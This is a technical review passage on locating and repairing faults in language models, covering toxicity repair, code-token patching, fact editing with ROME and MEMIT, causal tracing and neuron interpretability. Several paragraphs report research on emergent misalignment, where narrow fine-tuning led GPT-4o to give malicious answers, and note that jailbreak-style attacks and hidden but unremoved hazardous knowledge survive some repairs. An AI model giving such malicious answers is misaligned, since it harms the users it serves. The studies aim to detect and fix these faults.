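*IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied targeted repair to the text-generating models GPT-2 Large (812 million parameters), GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) and GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion). The fault was toxicity, the tendency to continue a prompt with abusive or offensive language. The models had learned this from web text in pretraining and had received no later training to suppress it.

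The repair data consisted of prompts with one toxic and one harmless continuation each. At every training step, IRepair takes four such pairs and calculates how sensitive each block is to the toxic text:

S(block) = ‖ ∇_block NLL(toxic continuation) ‖₂

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is low when the model considers a text likely. Its gradient shows how strongly each weight in the block affects that likelihood, and S is the length of the gradient. IRepair then trains only the block with the largest S, using the loss

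Loss = α · NLL(harmless continuation) + KL(repaired model ‖ original model)

The KL divergence measures how far the repaired model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text have moved from the original's. It penalizes side effects, and α, which Imtiaz and colleagues set to 0.5, controls the weight of the repair relative to this penalty. Because the selection starts again at every step, training can move from one block to another as the repair progresses.

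The main comparison was with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains all of a model's weights to prefer the better of two responses. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of the continuations for 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text. Perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting text, served as the measure of side effects. These are the averages for the three models:

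| | Original | DPO | IRepair with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (0 to 100) | 43.6 | 16.7 | 4.9 |
| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 17.1 | 20.6 | 19.0 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 27.6 | 33.8 | 29.9 |

IRepair removed more toxicity and did less damage to the models' predictions. But perplexity is a rather coarse measure of damage because it averages over every token of a text, so a model could lose a particular skill without much change in the score.

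Imtiaz and colleagues also examined whether the fault is concentrated in a few blocks. In GPT-2 Large, the most sensitive 20% of blocks had an average sensitivity 121% higher than the rest. The figure was 245% for GPT-2 XL and 1,138% for GPT-Neo. (The paper's abstract gives 773%, which is not the average of the three.) Sensitivity is therefore somewhat concentrated, but the degree varies almost tenfold between models of similar size. The calculation also used only toxic examples, so a block's high score may reflect sensitivity to any text rather than to toxicity in particular.

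A better test is to change the selection rule and measure the repair. When Imtiaz and colleagues always trained the *least* sensitive block, with the KL penalty in place, average toxicity stayed at 43.4. When they selected the most sensitive block once and trained only that block, toxicity fell to 28.0, but nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-2 XL. In that model, keeping the same block worked as well as updating the selection, with a toxicity of 4.3 against 4.7. The most sensitive block in GPT-2 XL was 28% more sensitive than the next one, compared with 8% or less in the other two models.

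These results are good evidence that the choice of block matters. They don't show how useful the gradient score is for choosing a block, because the comparison was with the least sensitive block, which is probably the worst one to train. Training a random block at each step would have been a more informative comparison.

### One neuron at a time in code models

*Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) introduces MENT, a method that makes much smaller changes to models that write code. MENT compares the model's next token with the token in a reference answer. If they differ, it changes the output weights of one neuron in a feed-forward layer and checks again. It repeats this until the tokens match or it has changed five neurons.

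MENT relies on each token in the vocabulary having a direction in the residual stream that raises that token's score. It subtracts the wrong token's direction from the right token's and adds a scaled version of the difference to one neuron's output weights. Whenever that neuron is active, it then pushes the model towards the right token. To choose the neuron, MENT ranks candidates by activation and gradient, tries them out, and selects the one that most improves the right token's rank.

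The tests covered three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In CodeLlama-7B, MENT raised the share of correct tokens from 77% to 89% on short Python tasks and from 58% to 81% on shell commands. It needed one neuron per error and about 15 seconds. But Gu and colleagues measured this on the same samples they had repaired, so the results show only that the patches took effect and that later patches mostly did not undo them.

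A separate benchmark of 450 prompts tested for side effects. Some prompts were related to the repaired one and needed the same new token, while the repair should not have affected the others. For CodeGen-2B, the new token was on average 4.6 ranks short of first place on related prompts before the repair and 1.5 ranks short afterwards, but its rank on unrelated prompts changed by 4.8. StarCoder2-3B showed the same pattern. CodeLlama-7B was the only model that improved more on related prompts than it changed on unrelated ones. These side effects would be expected from the mechanism, because the neuron is also active on other prompts and promotes the same token there.

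The successor to MENT is STAR, which Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, tested on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. STAR can change many neurons together and handle several errors in one batch. It calculates a weight change Δ from

v · Δ = s

where v is the vector that enters the second feed-forward matrix and s is the required shift in the residual stream. For a single error, the smallest solution has the same form as the shortest change in the worked example of the previous section. STAR doesn't apply Δ directly. It moves each weight in the direction that gradient descent would choose, by an amount proportional to the size of that weight's entry in Δ.

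On the Python tasks, with repairs made in batches, STAR brought CodeLlama-7B to 94.9% correct tokens, compared with 90.9% for plain gradient descent on the same kind of matrix. With OpenCoder-8B, both reached 99.7%. These scores, too, are for the samples used in the repair. STAR took about 0.64 seconds per error and gradient descent 0.36.

Gu and colleagues also scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well the repair carried over to related prompts and on how well it left unrelated ones alone:

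| Model and method | Related prompts | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, MENT | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| CodeLlama-7B, gradient descent | 0.988 | 0.039 |
| CodeLlama-7B, STAR | 0.925 | 0.114 |
| OpenCoder-8B, MENT | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| OpenCoder-8B, gradient descent | 0.904 | 0.525 |
| OpenCoder-8B, STAR | 0.378 | 0.891 |

By this measure, which uses probabilities instead of ranks, MENT's single-neuron patches hardly generalized. A version of STAR limited to a few neurons did no better. The methods that did generalize also changed the model's behavior on unrelated prompts, almost completely in CodeLlama-7B. No method did well on both in either model, although STAR came closer in StarCoder2-7B, with scores of 0.929 and 0.683.

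In one example of such a disturbance, StarCoder2 had to write a command ending in "path/to/job.sh" but wrote "script/to/script.sh". The repair taught it, among other corrections, to use "job" in place of "script", and STAR's repaired model then wrote "job/to/job.sh". The model repaired with plain gradient descent wrote the whole command correctly.

### Choosing the examples

All these methods need failing examples, and the choice of examples may matter as much as the choice of weights. Li and Wang's October 2025 study compared five ways of selecting examples for repairing toxic behaviour: random sampling, two methods that try to cover the variety in the data, one that prioritises examples with large gradients, and their own method, which ranks examples by their meaning.

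The paper's own method best balanced lower toxicity, preserved perplexity and low compute use, and it needed much less data for a similar result. But random sampling remained effective for large or robust models, and the selection methods that used more compute added little. The best amount of data also depended on the model and the repair method. This makes repair methods harder to compare, because a fixed set of examples may favour one of them.

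### Broad behaviour

Some faults affect a model's general behavior. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an editing method called DINM to make models refuse harmful requests. DINM takes one harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe response and finds the layer where the model's internal vectors for the two responses differ most. It then trains part of that layer's feed-forward weights for a few steps to produce the safe response, with a penalty for changing the model's answer to an ordinary question.

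The test prompts covered nine categories of unsafe content and included attacks designed to get around a model's training. The average rate of safe responses beyond the edited case rose from 43.5% to 86.7% for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% for Mistral-7B. That is a large effect for a single example, but it may be easier to achieve than it looks. Refusals are much the same whatever the request, so a model can learn to refuse more often without learning much about what is harmful. A harder test is whether the edited model still answers harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

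Wang, Zhang and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning and DPO mainly suppress the activation of toxic weights, while DINM makes the weights themselves less toxic. If they are right, that could be a reason to prefer targeted repair even when test scores are equal, because an attack might reactivate toxic weights that training had only suppressed.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studies an even broader fault. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang's team at OpenAI reproduced the effect with other narrow datasets and looked for its cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active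 at a time.

Several features became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. The most influential one responded to text in the voice of morally bad characters, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. This is better evidence than a gradient score that the feature is involved in the fault, because it shows that changing the feature changes the behaviour.

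The researchers repaired the misaligned model by fine-tuning it on secure code, without using the feature. After 30 steps with 120 examples in total, it no longer gave misaligned answers in their tests. The correction therefore spread from code to general questions, as the fault had, whereas single-neuron patches did not spread even to closely related prompts.

But experimenters had caused this fault by briefly fine-tuning a model that had behaved well, so a small change may have been enough to return it to its earlier state. A model whose fault dates from pretraining has no such state to return to, so the result is weak evidence that 120 examples would fix that kind of fault.

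### Targeted repair and fine-tuning at equal cost

The table lists one result for each main method, for the largest model where the papers give separate figures.

| Method | Largest model | Fault | Gain | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | VGG16 image classifier | Cats labelled as dogs | 21% fewer such errors | 98 test images broken, 106 fixed |
| RepTran | Vision Transformer, about 86 million | 18 sets of image errors | 74.7% of unseen target errors fixed | 1.5% of correct images broken |
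| IRepair with KL penalty | GPT-2 XL, 1.6 billion | Toxic text | Toxicity from 48.2 to 4.7 | WikiText-2 perplexity from 17.4 to 18.2 |
| MENT | CodeLlama, 7 billion | Wrong tokens in Python code | From 77% to 89% correct, on repaired samples | New token moved 2.2 ranks in unrelated prompts |
| STAR | OpenCoder, 8 billion | Wrong tokens in Python code | From 71% to 99.7% correct, on repaired samples | 0.89 out of 1 for leaving unrelated prompts alone |
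| DINM | Mistral, 7 billion | Unsafe answers | From 47% to 97% safe | Limited loss on general tasks |
| Corrective fine-tuning | GPT-4o, size undisclosed | Emergent misalignment | No misaligned answers in the tests | No comparable figure |

None of the papers compared targeted repair with fine-tuning when both used the same amount of computation. The comparisons for RepTran, STAR and IRepair come closest.

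Fine-tuning the same layer that RepTran repairs took far less computation than RepTran and fixed slightly more errors. STAR took longer than plain gradient descent. It was clearly better at balancing performance on related and unrelated prompts in two models, but worse in the third. Neither result suggests that a developer who can fine-tune one layer gains much from a special repair method.

IRepair has the strongest evidence in its favor, but with its KL penalty it used 2.4 to 3.4 times as many calculations as DPO and 1.2 to 2.6 times as much processor time. Without the penalty it needed less computation, and on GPT-Neo it used 30% fewer calculations than DPO while reducing toxicity to 5.7, compared with DPO's 12.3. Its perplexity was slightly better than DPO's on one text collection and slightly worse on the other. Among these experiments, this is the only one in which targeted repair of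 a language model clearly outperformed a standard alternative with less computation.

Even there, the settings make the cause of the gap uncertain. Imtiaz and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each method, and IRepair's final value was 20 times DPO's without the penalty and 50 times with it. They argue that IRepair tolerates larger steps because it changes only one block at a time, which is plausible and would be an advantage. But they report only one final setting and one random seed for each method, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if they had run DPO with a wider range of settings.

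The performance of the fine-tuning baseline with the same KL penalty may depend heavily on its settings. On GPT-2 XL, it reduced toxicity to 5.2, close to IRepair's 4.7, with about half the calculations, although perplexity on WikiText-2 was two points higher. On GPT-Neo, a model of similar size, it barely worked and left toxicity at 37.9, possibly because its settings were unsuitable for that model.

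A fairer experiment would run each method at several learning rates with the same amount of compute and compare toxicity at equal perplexity. It would also fine-tune a randomly chosen block, to separate the benefit of training fewer weights from the benefit of choosing them well. This would take little compute on models of this size. For much larger models, the most direct evidence here is OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o, which used ordinary fine-tuning on well-chosen examples without selecting any weights.

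## Locating and rewriting stored facts

A single fact is a much smaller target for editing than a tendency to write toxic text. If a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a researcher can look for the part of the network that supplies the city, change it, and check whether the model now answers "Paris". Locate-then-edit methods pick a layer and use a formula to compute a change to its weights. These edits work well on single facts in models with up to 12 billion parameters, but there is much less evidence that they work because the methods correctly locate where the fact is stored.

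### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a technique called causal tracing to find out which parts of a model supply a fact. It runs the model on the same prompt under three conditions:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual, and the program saves the vector at every token position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "Space Needle", before the first block. The model then usually gets the answer wrong.
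3. In the restored run, the program adds the noise again but replaces one later vector with the copy from the clean run. The remaining layers compute as usual.

The program repeats the third run for every position and layer. If one restored vector brings the answer back, that vector must carry information that the noise had destroyed. The measure is the indirect effect:

IE = P(answer | subject corrupted, one vector restored) − P(answer | subject corrupted)

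Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single vector recovered up to 8.7 of those points. The most effective vector was at the last token of the subject in layer 15. Vectors in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model produces its answer from there.

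The researchers next restored only what one type of layer adds to the residual stream. At the last subject token, the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers only 1.6. The researchers then restored a vector but kept the later feed-forward layers at that token in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The model therefore seems to need the middle feed-forward layers to process the subject before it can produce the answer.

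The researchers proposed that these layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add the model's stored information about it, which attention in later layers then copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### A feed-forward layer as a memory

A feed-forward layer computes B·σ(A·z + c) + d. The inner part, σ(A·z + c), is a list of numbers with one entry per neuron, and the matrix B turns this list into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat the list as a key k, the output as a value v, and the matrix as a memory W that retrieves the value:

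W k = v

Their editing method, ROME (short for Rank-One Model Editing), writes one new pair (k\*, v\*) into this memory. It requires the new matrix W + Δ to return v\* for k\*, and among all the matrices that do so it picks the one that least disturbs the values for other keys. If K is a matrix whose columns are keys from ordinary text, the problem is

minimise ‖ΔK‖² subject to Δk\* = r, where r = v\* − Wk\*

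The vector r is the gap between what the memory should return and what it returns now. Write C for KKᵀ, which records how often and how strongly neurons are active together in ordinary text. At the minimum, ΔC must equal Λk\*ᵀ for some vector Λ, by the standard method of Lagrange multipliers. Multiplying by the inverse of C and choosing Λ so that the constraint holds gives

Δ = Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = r / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

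The update is a column times a row, called a rank-one matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the weight matrix being edited has about 10 million weights, and the update generally changes nearly all of them, although 8,000 numbers are enough to describe the change.

To get the key, ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts followed by the subject and averages the neurons' activations at the subject's last token. To get the value, it uses gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. The search penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", because the vector should change the building's location but not what kind of thing it is. ROME therefore still requires some training, but it trains one vector instead of the weights. It estimates C once from a sample of Wikipedia text and can reuse it for every edit to that layer.

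### A worked example

Suppose that W is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, so the memory returns every key unchanged. The key (1, 0) should now return (0, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, let C also be the identity. The gap is

r = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

and the update Δ = r kᵀ has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which returns (0, 1) for the edited key, as required.

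A second key, (0.6, 0.8), belongs to a fact that nobody wanted to change. Before the edit it returned (0.6, 0.8), and now it returns (0, 1.4). The difference is (−0.6, 0.6), or 0.6 times r. The factor 0.6 is the dot product of the two keys, which measures their overlap. A key at a right angle to the edited one, such as (0, 1), has no overlap with it, so its value stays the same.

The matrix C can protect a key that occurs often. If the text sample contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times, the update still stores the new fact exactly but changes the output for the second key, (0.6, 0.8), by only 0.09 times r. However, the output for the rarer key (0, 1), which the simpler update left alone, now changes by −0.64 times r. ROME keeps the average disturbance low over ordinary text, so the damage to rare facts may be greater than the average.

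An edit is most likely to damage facts whose keys overlap with the edited fact's key, and these are probably facts about similar subjects. A test on random other facts would miss most of this damage. Meng and colleagues make the same point about zsRE, an older benchmark on which even methods that badly disturbed related facts scored well for leaving other answers unchanged.

### Many edits at once

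ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and others presented later in 2022, writes many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, give its objective for one layer in a general form:

minimise λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

Here K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and K₀ and V₀ hold the old ones. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the new facts and the old ones. Since WK₀ already equals V₀, setting the derivative to zero gives

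λ₁(ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + λ₂ΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0

where R = V₁ − WK₁ holds the gaps for all the new facts. Solving for Δ gives

Δ = λ₁RK₁ᵀ(λ₁K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Unlike ROME, this method does not treat the new facts as strict requirements. In the worked example, with K₀K₀ᵀ equal to the identity and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the edited key returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one. With λ₁ = 9, it returns (0.1, 0.9), and the disturbance to the second key is 0.54 times r. The solution approaches ROME's as λ₁ grows and AlphaEdit's as λ₂ grows. AlphaEdit is a later method that allows only changes that do not affect the old keys.

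This flexibility helps when edits conflict. The key depends only on the subject, so Pierre Curie's profession and birthplace share a key. If a developer computes new values for the two facts separately, no matrix can return both values for that key. MEMIT's formula would return something close to their average, and it is unclear whether the model could recover either fact from it. MEMIT can write thousands of facts in one batch, but a batch is harder when it has several facts about each subject instead of one.

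### The original results

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with several other methods, including MEND, which Mitchell and others introduced in 2021. MEND starts from the gradient that fine-tuning would use for the edit. In a linear layer, the gradient for a single token is also a column vector times a row vector. A second network, trained in advance on many sample edits, transforms these two vectors into the weight change, so MEND needs no theory of where facts are stored.

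The main test was CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to edit into the models. The paraphrase score below is the percentage of reworded prompts for which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The neighbour score is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the original answer is still more likely than the new one.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, paraphrases | GPT-2 XL, neighbours | GPT-J, paraphrases | GPT-J, neighbours |
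|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.7 | 78.1 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 87.9 | 40.4 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 48.7 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 65.4 | 37.9 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 75.4 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME was the only method that scored well on both paraphrases and neighbours in both models. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact itself reached 97.0 on paraphrases in GPT-2 XL, but its neighbour score fell to 5.5. On zsRE, a version of MEND trained on zsRE generalised better than ROME.

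The researchers used two methods, ROME and MEND, to edit GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the ROME edit, the model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, and it described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before. After the MEND edit, it said that Millikan worked in medicine too. But the ROME-edited model also wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate further claims that fit the edit but are likely to be false.

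ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. When 15 volunteers compared text from ROME with text from limited fine-tuning, they were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

These results are from 2022, on models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. The scores also compare only two answers, so a paraphrased prompt can count as a success even when the model's most likely answer is neither. Even so, a formula had changed facts more precisely than training had, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found the right layers.

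### Whether tracing shows where to edit

To test the connection, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers. They generalised best at layer 18, close to where the traces peaked.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this also holds for individual facts. Many facts in GPT-J seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. If tracing shows where to edit, those facts should be harder to change there. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the researchers measured how much of the answer's original probability tracing restored at each of several layers, and how well a ROME edit worked at the same layers.

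Tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6 of GPT-J, where ROME usually edits, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure overstates how much the choice of layer matters in practice. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But this can't fully explain the result, because Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with paraphrase and neighbour scores, in GPT-2 XL, and with constrained fine-tuning.

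They also tried other edits that should depend more on where a fact is stored, such as erasing it or making the model more confident of it. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. The link was clearest when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

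One reply, which Hase and colleagues make themselves, is that tracing finds where information about a fact is present while the model runs, whereas editing requires a place where a change will alter the answer. The two places can differ because the residual stream is a sum of the layers' outputs. If several layers together add 3 points to the score of "Seattle", an edit that makes a different layer add 6 points to "Paris" can change the answer without removing the points for "Seattle".

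According to this reply, causal tracing is still useful for studying models, but not for choosing the best layer to edit for a particular fact. It also means that a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact was stored. Ishimoto and colleagues found a similar result in image classifiers, where largely different sets of weights could repair the same error. Tracing did help identify the last subject token and the feed-forward layers as general targets, and edits work better there on average.

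If edits override old information instead of replacing it, the old fact may still be in the model. This matters little when an edit updates who is president, but it matters a great deal when a developer wants to remove dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. These methods were not ROME edits, but the results show that a changed answer does not prove that the stored knowledge has changed.

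It is still odd that edits work at so many layers. Hase and colleagues note that swapping layers in a Transformer can badly damage it, which suggests that information has to enter the residual stream at the right depth. Meng and colleagues had cited a different study, in which reordering layers made little difference. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network when they were moved to other layers. A vector that means "Paris" at one layer would then mean much the same at another, which may help to explain why the edits work.

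### Choosing a layer from gradients

Developers need to know which layer to edit, whether or not the fact is stored there. Datta, Liu and Chhabra studied this in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (February 2026). They first edited each fact at every layer to find the best layer for that fact. Then they looked for one fixed layer that worked well for all the facts in a dataset.

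In most of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, editing the fixed layer produced the new answer nearly as often as editing the best layer for each fact. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of biographies, where Gemma3-12B reached 85% with the fixed layer and 93% with the best layer for each fact. It reached 68% with the layer that causal tracing suggested. Good layers were largely the same across datasets but differed between models, so a developer would have to search again for each new model, but not for each fact.

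Trying every layer is slow, and so the paper proposes a shortcut called Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA). For each sample edit, it calculates the gradient of the model's loss for the old answer and for the new answer. It then scores layer L by

score(L) = Σ g_L(old answer) · g_L(new answer)

where g_L is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer L and the sum runs over the sample edits. The dot product is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. A high score therefore marks a layer whose weights strongly affect both answers. The method picks the highest-scoring layer without making any edits.

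In GPT-2 XL, LGA raised the overall score by an average of 1.9% compared with causal tracing across three editing methods. The gains were larger in Gemma3-12B, where the success rate rose by up to 19.2% on the edited prompts and up to 24.9% on rephrased ones. In one exception, an editing method scored better overall on WikiBio with the layer from causal tracing, because editing that layer preserved other facts better.

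On zsRE, LGA beat the average of three randomly chosen layers on the overall score by 3.8% in LLaMA2-7B and 10% in Gemma3-12B. It was slightly worse than the random layers at leaving other facts unchanged in Gemma3-12B and GPT-2 XL. Datta and colleagues report that causal tracing also beat random selection. This fits the earlier results reasonably well. Averaged over many facts, tracing roughly indicates which layers to edit, but it is little help for any single fact.

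Using gradients to choose which layer to edit can work worse than choosing at random. An earlier gradient method, SaLEM, chose a layer in GPT-2 XL where 69% of zsRE edits succeeded, compared with 85% for the random layers. IRepair's gradient scores could also do worse than random selection, since Imtiaz and colleagues didn't compare the two.

### What locating and editing cost

In GPT-2 XL, LGA was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, while causal tracing was sometimes no faster. Causal tracing needs a separate run for each token position and layer, or 480 runs for a ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model.

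The computation needed grows with the model's size and its number of layers. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so tracing one such prompt would take 1,260 runs of a model 270 times as large, or about 700 times as much computation (roughly 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations). Tracing a thousand facts would still take less than a millionth of the computation used to train the model.

The edit itself should also be computationally feasible. For a layer with 16,384 neurons, the matrix C has about 268 million entries and takes up about a gigabyte. The developer computes it once, and each edit then needs a short search for the new value and some matrix arithmetic. The larger obstacle for very large models is holding all the weights in memory, which any use of the model requires anyway. Computing requirements are therefore not a good reason to expect these methods to fail at scale.

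### Whether neurons have single roles

The chosen layer still contains millions of weights. A more precise repair would change only the neurons involved in the fault, but this requires their roles to be clear enough to identify.

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought single neurons were not suitable targets for editing. Single neurons often respond to inputs that seem to have nothing in common. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts. Changing a neuron to correct one behaviour would then disturb others unpredictably. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

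Early results on facts were also discouraging. Meng and colleagues tested a method by Dai and others that finds the neurons most responsible for a fact and changes only those. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 28.7% of cases after editing, up from 22.2% before.

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, disputes the standard view. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape that cats and cars share.

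For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Many functions that seem unrelated have a common origin. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

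Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because it is possible to know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce an answer.

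Other groups have found supporting evidence with different methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. They found that sets of neurons were about as small as sets of sparse autoencoder features. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

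Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron has one clear role but contributes to two unrelated facts at once, so a developer who altered it to correct an answer about the Gospel might well break the answer about the program. A developer who knew the neuron's role would at least know what to test.

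The same study provides the most direct evidence on whether facts are stored locally. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to the fact. Facts therefore seem to be spread across many neurons that can still be interpreted. This would explain why changing a few neurons did so little in 2022. It also suggests that a precise repair is possible in principle but would have to adjust many neurons together.

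Some evidence suggests that readable neurons are also useful for controlling a model. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used their output vectors to steer the model's behaviour. This worked about as well as steering methods that need training. But steering adds a vector while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so this result doesn't show how well permanently editing the same neurons would work.

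### Larger models and mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models use mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these layers contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons of one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any token.

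Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in a 35-billion-parameter model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than any other. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but the published sparsity figures cover only the 35-billion-parameter model.

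*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined how sparsity changes with size in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high in the largest because it has many more neurons.

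The side effects of a ROME edit depend on how much keys overlap, and a key is the list of neuron activations in the layer. If unrelated tokens use a smaller share of the neurons in a larger model, their keys should overlap less, so a single edit might do less damage. But finding the cause of a fault means examining every neuron that contributes to it, and that number grows with model size. Researchers could give much of this work to AI agents, as Tigges and colleagues did when they generated their descriptions.

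Mixture-of-experts models also raise a difficulty that these measurements don't address. ROME relies on a subject always reaching the same matrix. With a router, the words before "Space Needle" may affect which experts process its last token, so an edit to one expert could work for some phrasings of a question and have no effect on others. Editing all the experts would avoid this, but each has its own neurons and therefore its own keys, so the developer would need enough text to estimate a separate matrix C for each. How serious this problem is depends on how consistently the router sends a subject to the same experts. A developer could check this before editing by recording which experts the router chooses for a few dozen paraphrases.

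## What repeated edits cost

Most of the results in the previous section come from single edits. A model in use would keep needing corrections, and each new edit has to work on weights that earlier edits have already changed. On models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, the older editing methods usually ruin the model within a few thousand edits, and ROME can do so within 25 edits. Newer methods have kept most changes working through 10,000 to 20,000 edits, but in the longest run the model became much worse at questions about similar subjects. Methods that store the fixes outside the original weights do less damage, but they often fail to recognise a question to which a fix applies.

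### Forgotten edits and lost abilities

In batch editing, a developer computes one weight change for many facts together, while in sequential editing, the developer makes a series of changes, each for a single fact or a small group and each starting from the weights left by the previous one. The model may forget earlier edits, and it may lose general abilities such as judging grammar or answering exam questions. Editing collapse is the point at which the loss of general abilities makes the model useless.

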